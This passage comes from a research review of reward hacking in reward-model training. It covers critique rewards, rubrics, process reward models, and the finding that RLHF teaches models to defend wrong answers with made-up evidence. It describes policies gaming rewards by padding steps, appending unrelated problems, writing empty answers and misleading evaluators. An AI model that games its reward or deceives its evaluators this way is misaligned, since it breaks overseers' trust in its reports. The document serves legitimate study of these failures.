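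*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. A human expert preferred the second of two sets because the first left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit. The expert also noted that the second set omitted a required idea. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, made the same choice, but o3 gave three of the expert's four points while o3-mini gave none. o3-mini praised the emoji and the heading, which described the ads as under 100 characters, but didn't check their length. A policy trained on o3-mini's verdicts could earn reward by putting that heading above ads of any length.

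*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models choose the right response but give a flawed critique. Among correct choices, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. On maths problems, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning, since the answer to a maths problem is harder to guess than which of two responses is better. The researchers counted a critique as flawed if it did not match what a human annotator had written, so some of the critiques counted as flawed may have been valid.

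Training a reward model on choices alone can make its reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured the share of human reasons that a reward model also gave. This share fell from 25% to 21% when they rewarded only correct choices, and rose to 37% when they also rewarded reasons that matched the human ones. With choices alone, the share of the model's reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

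### Turning a critique into a reward

Wang, Wang and colleagues used the HelpSteer3 data, in which annotators had explained their preferences in writing. Their reward model critiques two responses and picks one. GPT-5 mini then extracts the main arguments from the model's critique and the human's, leaving out minor complaints, and measures how well they match. *Precision* ($P$) is the share of the model's arguments that the human also made, and *recall* ($R$) is the share of the human's arguments that the model found. The researchers combine the two in their harmonic mean, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. The reward model's own reward is

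$$
\begin{cases}
-1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format}\\
0 & \text{if the choice is wrong}\\
1 & \text{if the choice is right but } F_1 \le 0.5\\
1+\lambda & \text{if the choice is right and } F_1 > 0.5
\end{cases}
$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the value of a good critique.

Suppose an annotator prefers response B to response A because A flatters the user, gives false advice about hot water and ends with padding. If a reward model's output lists the hot water advice and B's toothbrush as reasons, its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1/3, so $F_1$ is 0.4 and the model gets no bonus. If the output also lists the padding, $F_1$ rises to 0.67 and the model gets the bonus.

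The human critique makes the check much more reliable. On 49 critiques the researchers had labelled, GPT-5 mini judged 86% correctly when it matched their main arguments against the human critique, but only 49% when they asked it directly whether each critique was sound.

Most preference datasets contain no written reasons, so the researchers used the data that had human reasons to train another model to predict the reward from a critique, then applied that model to the rest. They kept updating it during training because the critiques it scored were changing. Giving the bonus only where human reasons existed worked worse than never giving it.

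Removing the reward for critiques lowered average accuracy to 61.6% on seven benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the better response. The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the full method, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%, so the gain is just under 2 points. The effect was larger when the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter assistant for 100 steps with each kind of reward model and had four other models compare the results on Arena Hard. The assistant trained with the critique-based reward model won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%. It also wrote shorter answers, so padding does not explain its lead. Apart from length, these tests measured answer quality, not reward hacking.

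### How reward models exploited the critiques

A generative reward model is itself trained to maximise a reward, so it can hack that reward. When Wang, Wang and colleagues first scored critiques by recall alone, the model learned to write far too many criticisms, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark results. In the bleach example, a list of 20 complaints that includes the annotator's three has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.15. Its $F_1$ is 0.26, so it would get no bonus under the final rule.

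The problem continued after the switch to $F_1$. In long training runs, the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its outputs became very long, and the reward for critiques rose while the reward for choosing correctly fell. Presumably GPT-5 mini was counting each repetition as another match. In response, the researchers told GPT-5 mini to check for repeated arguments first.

Wang, Liu and colleagues allowed each of the reward model's reasons to match only one human reason, so that a single vague criticism could not count several times. When they rewarded reasons alone, the model made choices that contradicted its own reasoning. Their final reward multiplies the score for reasons by the score for the choice, so a wrong choice receives no reward. An assistant trained with this reward model scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one whose reward model was trained on choices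 alone.

Training a reward model to match annotators' reasons does not remove the annotators' biases. Someone who enjoyed a compliment in a response might sincerely write that the response was "warm and thorough", and the reward model would learn to produce the same reason.

### Feedback in words without written reasons

Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, derive text feedback from ordinary preference pairs. They train a reward model to write the preferred response, whether shown the rejected response or the preferred one. For a new response, each token gets +1 up to the first point where the reward model would have written something else. After that, a token gets −1 if it differs from what the reward model would write next and 0 if it matches.

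The researchers directly measured two exploits, writing longer summaries and refusing too often. In a dataset of dialogue summaries, 61% of the preferred summaries were the longer of the pair. Ordinary reinforcement learning increased the average length of a 7-billion-parameter model's summaries from 147 to 164, but with the new rewards the average was 145. In safety training, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to refuse too often, and its helpfulness score fell from −2.65 to −12.23. With the new rewards, the score fell only to −4.03, and safety improved more than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning.

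Summing the token rewards into one score per response still kept responses from growing longer, so this benefit did not depend on where the rewards were placed. Summing did much less to prevent excessive refusals, with a helpfulness score of −8.22. The method records no reason for any preference, so its feedback is closer to an automatic correction than to a critique.

### Criteria as a reward

A rubric states what matters before anyone sees the response. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, usually based on a reference answer. During training, GPT-4o mini checks each response against the criteria. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

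$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall.

Using that single score, they compared rubrics from different sources on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Training on a judge's overall rating, without a rubric or reference answer, gave a score of 23.9%. Physicians' rubrics raised it to 34.8%, and rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics that the model wrote without reference answers gave 32.0%. Expert knowledge evidently helps, but experts don't have to write every criterion. But because HealthBench also scores responses against a rubric,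 these results cannot show whether the policy improved in ways that no criterion covered.

### Meeting the criteria without improving

A policy can exploit a rubric by getting credit for criteria it has not met, or by meeting every criterion while getting worse at something the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested for both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong model to check the criteria. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the same responses.

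Of the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit, the researchers measured the share that all three frontier models marked as unmet. With the weak checker, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both checkers made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit to responses that met only half of a two-part requirement, only implied a required claim, or were only on roughly the right topic.

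A better checker did not solve the second problem. In the medical run with the strong checker, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to checking truth or penalising unwanted content. Such weighting rewards a policy for adding material, as did the factuality training that had no label for irrelevance. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers trained each setup only once.

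Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted exploits to study cause and effect, adding a bonus to the judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. A model that scored 42.8 on HealthBench reached 47.4 after normal training, but only 36.1 when self-praise earned a bonus.

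The policy seemed to find an exploit sooner when the feature already occurred more often in good answers. In instruction-following tasks, favoured words were slightly more common in good answers, and the policy was exploiting them by step 116. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the policy didn't exploit it until step 478. This fits the argument about incidental differences, although the evidence comes from only six runs.

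### When easy criteria outweigh a serious fault

Adding up criteria lets a policy make up for a serious fault with easy extras. Suppose the bleach question has this rubric, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response A with three tips added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a suitable dilution | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Warns against mixing bleach with ammonia or acids | 1.0 | Not met | Not met |
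| Avoids recommending hot water | 0.9 | Not met | Not met |
| Recommends opening a window | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Explains how to stop mould returning | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests testing a small area first | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **0.24** | **0.55** |

Adding only the missing warning about poisonous gas would raise the reward to 0.48. Adding the three tips raises it more, even though the answer still recommends hot water and omits the warning.

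*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this pattern in medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on summed criteria and measured *coverage*, its score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, and *appropriateness*, its score on separate physician-written criteria held out of training. A model judged both. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one answer, the advice to call emergency services came after more than 2,000 characters. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

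The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same sum, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of which must hold within a group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
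| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers barely helped, so length was not the main cause. In the best case, changing how the criteria were combined recovered over a third of the loss. In the bleach rubric, a safety group might contain the warning, the hot-water criterion and the open window. An answer would then earn nothing for mentioning the window unless it also met the other two criteria. However, the group scores are still added together, and every trained policy still scored well below the starting model on appropriateness.

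The effect also varied by task. On writing tasks, training on summed criteria improved appropriateness by 16 points, and judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained policy.

### Changing the criteria during training

Some remedies make the rubric harder to memorize. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly leave out some of the criteria at each training step, so a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. They trained Qwen3-8B with a weaker judge and tracked its progress with a stronger one. With a fixed rubric, the weaker judge's score on hard medical questions kept rising, reaching 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell.

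Leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine, and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. This slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 for the fixed rubric. The method also leaves the list of criteria unchanged, so the reward still does not penalize faults that no criterion covers.

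The bleach rubric misses the omitted warning about poisonous gas only if its author forgets to list it. Listing it gives the rubric an advantage over comparing responses A and B, since both omit the warning. But none of the six criteria penalises the compliments or the padded second paragraph, and an author who had never heard that people use hot water with bleach would not have listed that either. A general criterion such as "explains the reason for each step" might even reward the false sentence, because it gives a reason. An annotator writing a critique of response A could object to all of these faults while reading it, without having predicted any.

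Several projects therefore revise the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to revise and reweight criteria during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares responses from the current policy with those from a reference policy to produce new criteria. It improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics on several benchmarks, but these benchmarks did not measure reward hacking.

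If the policy started opening every answer with a compliment, comparing its answers with the reference policy's could reveal the change and lead to a criterion against it. The comparison would be less likely to reveal a missing safety warning if the reference policy also left it out.

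## Whether scoring each step closes exploits or opens new ones

Segment labels and rubrics both divide a judgement into parts, which a developer then has to combine into a reward. Supporters of scoring every step say it stops training from rewarding answers that reason badly but end well. Critics say each scored step gives the policy a new target to exploit. In most training experiments so far, policies did find such exploits, but how soon they appeared and how severe they were depended on how the researchers combined the scores and whether anything else checked the result.

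A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the solution as a whole. Nearly all of the evidence on scoring each step comes from mathematics. Maths problems have known answers, so researchers can see when a policy's reward rises but its accuracy does not, which they can rarely do with an assistant's everyday answers.

### The original case for step labels

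A model asked to simplify 16/64 could cross out the two sixes and get 1/4, which is the right answer reached by an invalid method. Training that checks only final answers would reinforce that method, but an annotator marking each step would reject it.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested step-by-step scoring on maths problems. They released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps, and reported that their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They also compared step labels with outcome labels on identical sets of solutions, using a large reward model in place of human annotators. Step labels produced better reward models regardless of how many solutions they used.

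Part of that advantage may be specific to the dataset. Lightman and colleagues note that MATH arguably has an unusual number of solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which makes checking final answers look worse than it would elsewhere. They therefore preferred to compare step labels with the large reward model's labels for whole solutions, and step labels still produced better results.

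OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) also claimed that the method benefits alignment because it directly trains a model to reason in ways people endorse. A post sharing the announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that the experiments measured capability and supported the alignment claim only by analogy.

The early successes also came mainly from using process reward models to choose among finished solutions. This puts little optimization pressure on the reward model, because the policy that writes the solutions doesn't change. During training, hundreds of updates push the policy toward text that scores well. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models for selecting answers, but that their advantage in reinforcement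 learning is less clear and reward hacking can be severe.

Because human step labels are expensive, many later projects generated them automatically. One common method is to have a model continue a partial solution many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), another survey, cites a finding that such labels are often worse than human ones. A count of successful continuations also estimates whether the solution is likely to succeed, whereas a human label usually records whether the step is correct.

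### One solution under four aggregation rules

An *aggregation rule* turns the step scores into one reward. Suppose a process reward model gives a solution's three sound steps 0.9 each and its wrong conclusion 0.2. The table compares this solution with a correct one and with two that exploit the reward in different ways.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
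| Wrong conclusion | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.725 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The same, with six trivial steps before the last | 0.9 three times, 0.95 six times, 0.2 | 8.6 | 0.86 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One empty sentence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct conclusion | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The padded wrong solution scores more than twice as high as the correct one under the sum. The mean is harder to inflate, but 15 trivial steps would be enough to lift the wrong solution above the correct one. Padding doesn't change the minimum or the last score. However, an empty sentence scores higher than the correct solution under the minimum, the last score and the mean. Only the sum gives the policy a reason to do more work, and it doesn't distinguish useful work from padding.

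Whether an empty sentence earns a high score depends on what the reward model predicts. A model that predicts whether a step contains an error should score it highly, because it contains none, but a model that estimates the chance of success has no basis for a score near certainty.

### High rewards for wrong answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when ordinary training uses each kind of reward model. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. One run used a Skywork reward model that estimates the chance of success, so they took the last step's score. The other used a Qwen reward model that looks for the first error, so they took the lowest step score.

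With the Skywork model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%, about one of the competition's 30 problems. The policy had learned to write elaborate, flawed solutions. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. That policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

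To find out how much of the Skywork reward came from style, the researchers used a rephrasing test. They took the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition and reworded them without changing the mathematics. Better reasoning should keep its reward after rewording, whereas a favoured turn of phrase should lose it. The untrained policy's average reward was 0.246, the trained policy's was 0.641, and the reworded solutions' was 0.472. The share of the gain due to style was therefore

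$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

The other 57% remained after rewording, but it is unlikely to come from better reasoning, because the policy still got nearly every training problem wrong. It may come from a kind of content that the reward model scores highly, such as long chains of algebra.

Testing the reward model on ordinary solutions would probably not have revealed the problem. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions from an existing benchmark, a larger Skywork model's scores fell by only 0.02 on average. Style began to matter after training had produced the kind of text the reward model scores highly, as happened with length in the earlier example.

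This was a severe test. The policy was small and the problems were very hard for it, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. The reward also did not depend on the final answer. The test shows that a high step score can be almost no evidence of correctness, but it does not show how often this happens when a policy can already solve many of its training problems.

### Adding steps, merging steps and changing the subject

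In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a stronger policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and compared several ways of using the same step judgements. PRM800K's 800,000 labels covered only 12,000 problems, so they replaced annotators with a model that checked every solution 16 times, and took the majority vote on each step. The votes matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. They used this data to train a reward model that writes an explanation and a judgement for each step, then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution.

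Their simplest reward used only the final verdict. The policy learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append an unrelated one that it could already solve. The reward model judged the appended problem and gave full marks. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on the test problems dropped to almost zero. The researchers stopped this by rewarding only responses that contained exactly one marked answer and nothing after it.

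Solution appending is weak evidence against step scoring, because a reward model that gave a verdict without checking any steps also collapsed in runs without the format rules. That collapse took about 400 training steps, so checking each step seems to have made the reward easier to exploit, but it did not create the weakness.

Step inflation, by contrast, came directly from scoring steps. One reward combined the verdict $y$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, with the share of steps judged correct, $k$ out of $n$:

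$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

The wrong solution in the table has three correct steps out of four, so it would earn 0.30. Adding the six trivial steps would raise that to 0.36. In training, the policy split simple arithmetic into ever smaller steps. A problem it solved in 19 steps early in the run took 39 later.

Another design, *Selective Advantage*, reinforces correct steps in solutions with above-average rewards and discourages incorrect steps in the rest. It leaves alone the correct steps of a failed solution, but it also led to step inflation. As solutions grew longer, the reward model missed more of their errors, so it flagged fewer steps for the method to discourage.

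A third design, which Rahman and colleagues took from earlier work, divides each step's reward by the number of steps. Each step in a solution with ten correct steps then earns 0.1, while the step in a correct one-step solution earns 1. The policy learned to put its entire solution into one step. Both inflation and merging appeared in runs without step penalties, which are terms added to the reward to control the number of steps.

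With the format rules in place, the policy trained with rewards from the step-checking model averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy rewarded for correct final answers. The step-checking model judged each step, but the reward used only its final verdict. A separate comparison on three of the benchmarks suggests that using the step judgements directly can help further. Selective Advantage, which does this, scored 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone and 38% for answer checking.

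The written explanations seem to have mattered more than the division into steps. On the same three benchmarks, a policy trained with a reward model that judged each step without writing an explanation scored 34.0%, hardly better than the 33.5% for a policy whose reward model judged only the whole solution.

### Giving every step the credit of the worst one

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute much of the hacking to how reinforcement learning passes rewards back to earlier steps. Normally, a step gets credit for its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. In the solution with the wrong conclusion, the four steps would get 2.9, 2.0, 1.1 and 0.2. The opening step gets the most credit, and would get even more if the policy inserted trivial steps after it. In a solution from their own training run, this rule made the introductory "thinking" steps more likely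 and the incorrect working less likely, and the policy learned to think about problems without solving them.

Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum. If $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $w$ is the position of the worst step, step $t$ gets the credit

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

All four steps of the example now get 0.2. The reasoning behind this is that earlier steps led to the worst one, and later steps cannot repair it. To avoid rewriting the training code, the researchers approximate the minimum by reweighting the scores:

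$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

A small $T$ puts almost all the weight on the lowest score. At the paper's setting of $T = 0.1$, the reweighted scores in the example sum to 0.202, and adding the six trivial steps raises the total only to 0.204.

The reward model learned from the human labels in PRM800K. When a 7-billion-parameter maths model was trained on the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25, even when the reward also included some verified answers. Using the minimum step score instead kept training stable for more than 200 steps. The best version of the policy averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training and 48.3% for a policy trained only on verified answers. Runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy as runs with only verified answers.

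Then, at step 270, the policy began using an exploit that the minimum doesn't prevent. It wrote nothing, or irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday." The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score can't reflect that no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on step scores alone. When they also rewarded verified answers on a tenth of the problems, training stayed stable and the average rose to 53.3%.

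That remedy has not proved dependable. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used the same code, the same credit rule and another reward model trained on PRM800K. Their 7-billion-parameter maths policy collapsed within 50 training steps, and a smaller one collapsed after several hundred. Both ended up writing almost nothing, and the reward model scored this output at about 0.65. Using verified answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse or reliably delay it, and in one case the collapse came earlier.

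Gadetsky and colleagues also trained a reward model without any human labels. A language model judged several solutions together and estimated where the first error in each most plausibly was, and they trained the reward model to match these estimates. Both maths policies completed training on this reward with no sign of hacking. A general-purpose Qwen model hacked it after about 100 training steps by writing one correct opening step and stopping.

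The two reward models differed in both their labels and their training method. To separate the effects of these differences, the researchers trained a third reward model on the machine-made labels, using the ordinary method they had used for the human labels. With only the labels changed, the empty answers disappeared and the policy instead wrote its full solution as one long step.

People would reject an empty answer at a glance, so the reward model failed to match human judgement, and $R^{\text{train}}$ departed from $R^{\text{human}}$. But the feedback format may have contributed. Annotators who judge whether a step is correct never have to say whether the solution is finished, so even a careful expert would rightly give a good mark for correctness to a sentence that only announces a solution.

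### Letting a verified answer decide

Developers can also restrict when the step scores count. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) addresses a weakness of answer checking. Its training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every solution is wrong, they all get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Starting with a small Qwen model, this happened on 46% of the training problems in MATH and 83% of those in a harder collection.

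Their gate uses the verified answers alone whenever a group contains both right and wrong solutions. The step scores take over only if every solution in the group is wrong. Step $j$ of solution $i$ then gets credit for its own score and all later ones, relative to the rest of the group:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the group's average and $\sigma(c)$ its standard deviation. The researchers tested the gate both with this formula and with a cruder reward that multiplies all the step scores together. The averages below are for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on six maths benchmarks.

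| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verified answers only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, no gate | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, with gate | 26.7% |
| Relative step scores, no gate | 21.7% |
| Relative step scores, with gate (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Most of the protection comes from the gate, which was effective even with the crude product. The gain over verified answers alone was only 3 points, and under 2 points with a 7-billion-parameter policy.

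Agrawal and colleagues prove that a policy can't hack their formula by finding a style that raises or scales every credit in a group equally, because the relative credits stay the same. But step inflation doesn't affect every solution in a group equally. If one wrong solution has four steps and another has the same four plus six trivial ones, their opening steps get credits of 2.9 and 8.6, and training favours the padded solution. The gate limits the damage to problems on which every attempt fails, but these can be a large share of problems early in training.

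On a set of such hard problems, the policy trained directly on the product of step scores received 0.51 from the reward model used in training, but only 0.03 from a second one. VeriGate's policy received 0.20 from the first and 0.14 from the second. These results are good evidence that the policy trained on the product exploited quirks of the training reward model. They are weaker evidence for the researchers' suggestion that VeriGate improved the reasoning, because both policies answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly.

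Checking the final answer doesn't always prevent exploits either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still passed the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates.

### From maths problems to assistants

The evidence closest to everyday assistants comes from agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training agents, describes how agents rewarded for each step on a web page can fill in fields forever and never submit the form. It recommends withholding rewards for extras such as efficiency until the task succeeds, while always rewarding safety and verified progress. If every reward depended on success, an agent that always failed would learn nothing. VeriGate's gate addresses the same problem in a different way.

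*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a similar failure in agents that edit video. After 30 updates with a fixed weight on step scores, the step reward kept rising while the reward for the finished edit fell. The agent kept gathering evidence but often stopped before producing a result. The researchers then reduced the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, so step scores guided only the start of training. On one type of task, this improved the score by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 for training on results alone.

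Much like the maths policies, these agents exploited their rewards by doing more of whatever earned step rewards and less of what finished the task. In both tasks, though, researchers could check the outcome. Many requests to an assistant have no verifiable outcome, so developers cannot use one to gate the step scores. Individual steps are also harder to judge outside mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the correctness of a single action is often unclear, so developers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome.

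Machine-made labels can still be fairly accurate in such settings. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching for documents, the labels agreed with a human audit on 84% of steps in 50 attempts. *PRO-Step* also kept only the preference pairs in which the preferred step led to a clearly better final answer, but training without this filter worked about equally well. The study measured answer quality, not reward hacking. It also used a fixed set of pairs, which gives a policy less opportunity to search for exploits than if its own new responses were repeatedly scored.

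In the bleach example, the natural steps are sentences. If the reward were the mean of the sentence scores, the policy could offset the false sentence about hot water by adding obvious truths, such as "Bleach is a common household cleaner." If the reward were the minimum, the false sentence would determine the reward for the whole answer, so the policy would have a stronger incentive to remove it. But "Happy to help with your grout!" contains no error and would score better than either version. None of the four rules would penalize the missing warning.

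Much of this depends on giving harmless but useless text a good score. If each of the six trivial steps in the table scored −0.05 for adding nothing, instead of 0.95 for being correct, they would lower the sum from 2.9 to 2.6. An empty sentence scored the same way would earn less than any attempt at a solution. The relevance penalty that Wu and colleagues used worked similarly. A policy could still exploit errors in such scores, but it would have to find text that the reward model wrongly scores as useful, which is harder than finding text without errors.

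## Whether any format can catch an error the annotator does not see

An annotator who does not notice an error will not rank the response lower for it, mark the sentence, correct it or criticise it, so this problem affects every feedback format. No reward model or aggregation rule can by itself close the gap between what annotators approve ($R^{\text{human}}$) and what is true ($R^{*}$).

Annotators miss errors for different reasons. One in a hurry may skim past the sentence about hot water in the bleach answer. One who believes that heat strengthens bleach will agree with the sentence even after reading it carefully. If the assistant had claimed to have looked up the manufacturer's instructions, no annotator could tell from the reply whether it had. A format that requires closer reading might help the hurried annotator, but it wouldn't correct the other's belief about bleach or let either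 of them check what the assistant did outside the text.

### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to notice. In one task, the model answered reading questions from QuALITY about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, which had an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests.

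For the reading questions, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B against two reward models in separate runs. One was task-specific and learned from judgements that people had made, without a time limit, of arguments about such questions. The other was general and learned from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward after a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well (0.59) as one evaluator's verdicts did with another's (0.63).

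People then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes per question. The 10 programmers, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts and had already dismissed candidates who were careless or who agreed blindly with the model.

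| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The *false approval rate* is the share of wrong responses that evaluators accepted as right, and the researchers calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin, though partly because "not sure" counted as a rejection.

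Carelessness does not explain the rise in evaluators' error rate. Readers used their full three minutes on outputs from both before and after RLHF. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in every setting, so a few gullible people did not cause the increase either.

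The trained reading model seems to have become better at defending wrong answers. Both versions invented evidence, but the earlier version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical. The earlier version was also more likely to begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. When the trained model used made-up economic figures to support a wrong answer about open-access journals, an evaluator agreed and cited the figures as the reason.

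The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied on their own tests. In one pair of incorrect programs, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, and the earlier model's passed 58.3%. But the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards only for right answers or programs that passed every test. On 160 of the questions, correctness rose while approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals increased far less than under the original rewards. Readers often found the arguments unconvincing and chose "not sure", because the model had not been rewarded for arguing well. Programmers became more confident and better calibrated. The researchers concluded that flaws in the original rewards had taught the models to exploit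 human weaknesses.

### A reward model that never saw the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found a simpler explanation for the reading results. The two reward models received the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, but not the passage. They could therefore reward a plausible argument but could not check it against the passage.

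The policy received only the beginning of each passage, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model used to train it couldn't identify that answer either. When the critics reran the original training, the policy learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time.

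They then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both it and the policy the whole passage. They switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. As the reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model and prompts but again withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the policy, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Part of the original result therefore depended on the choice of model or prompt.

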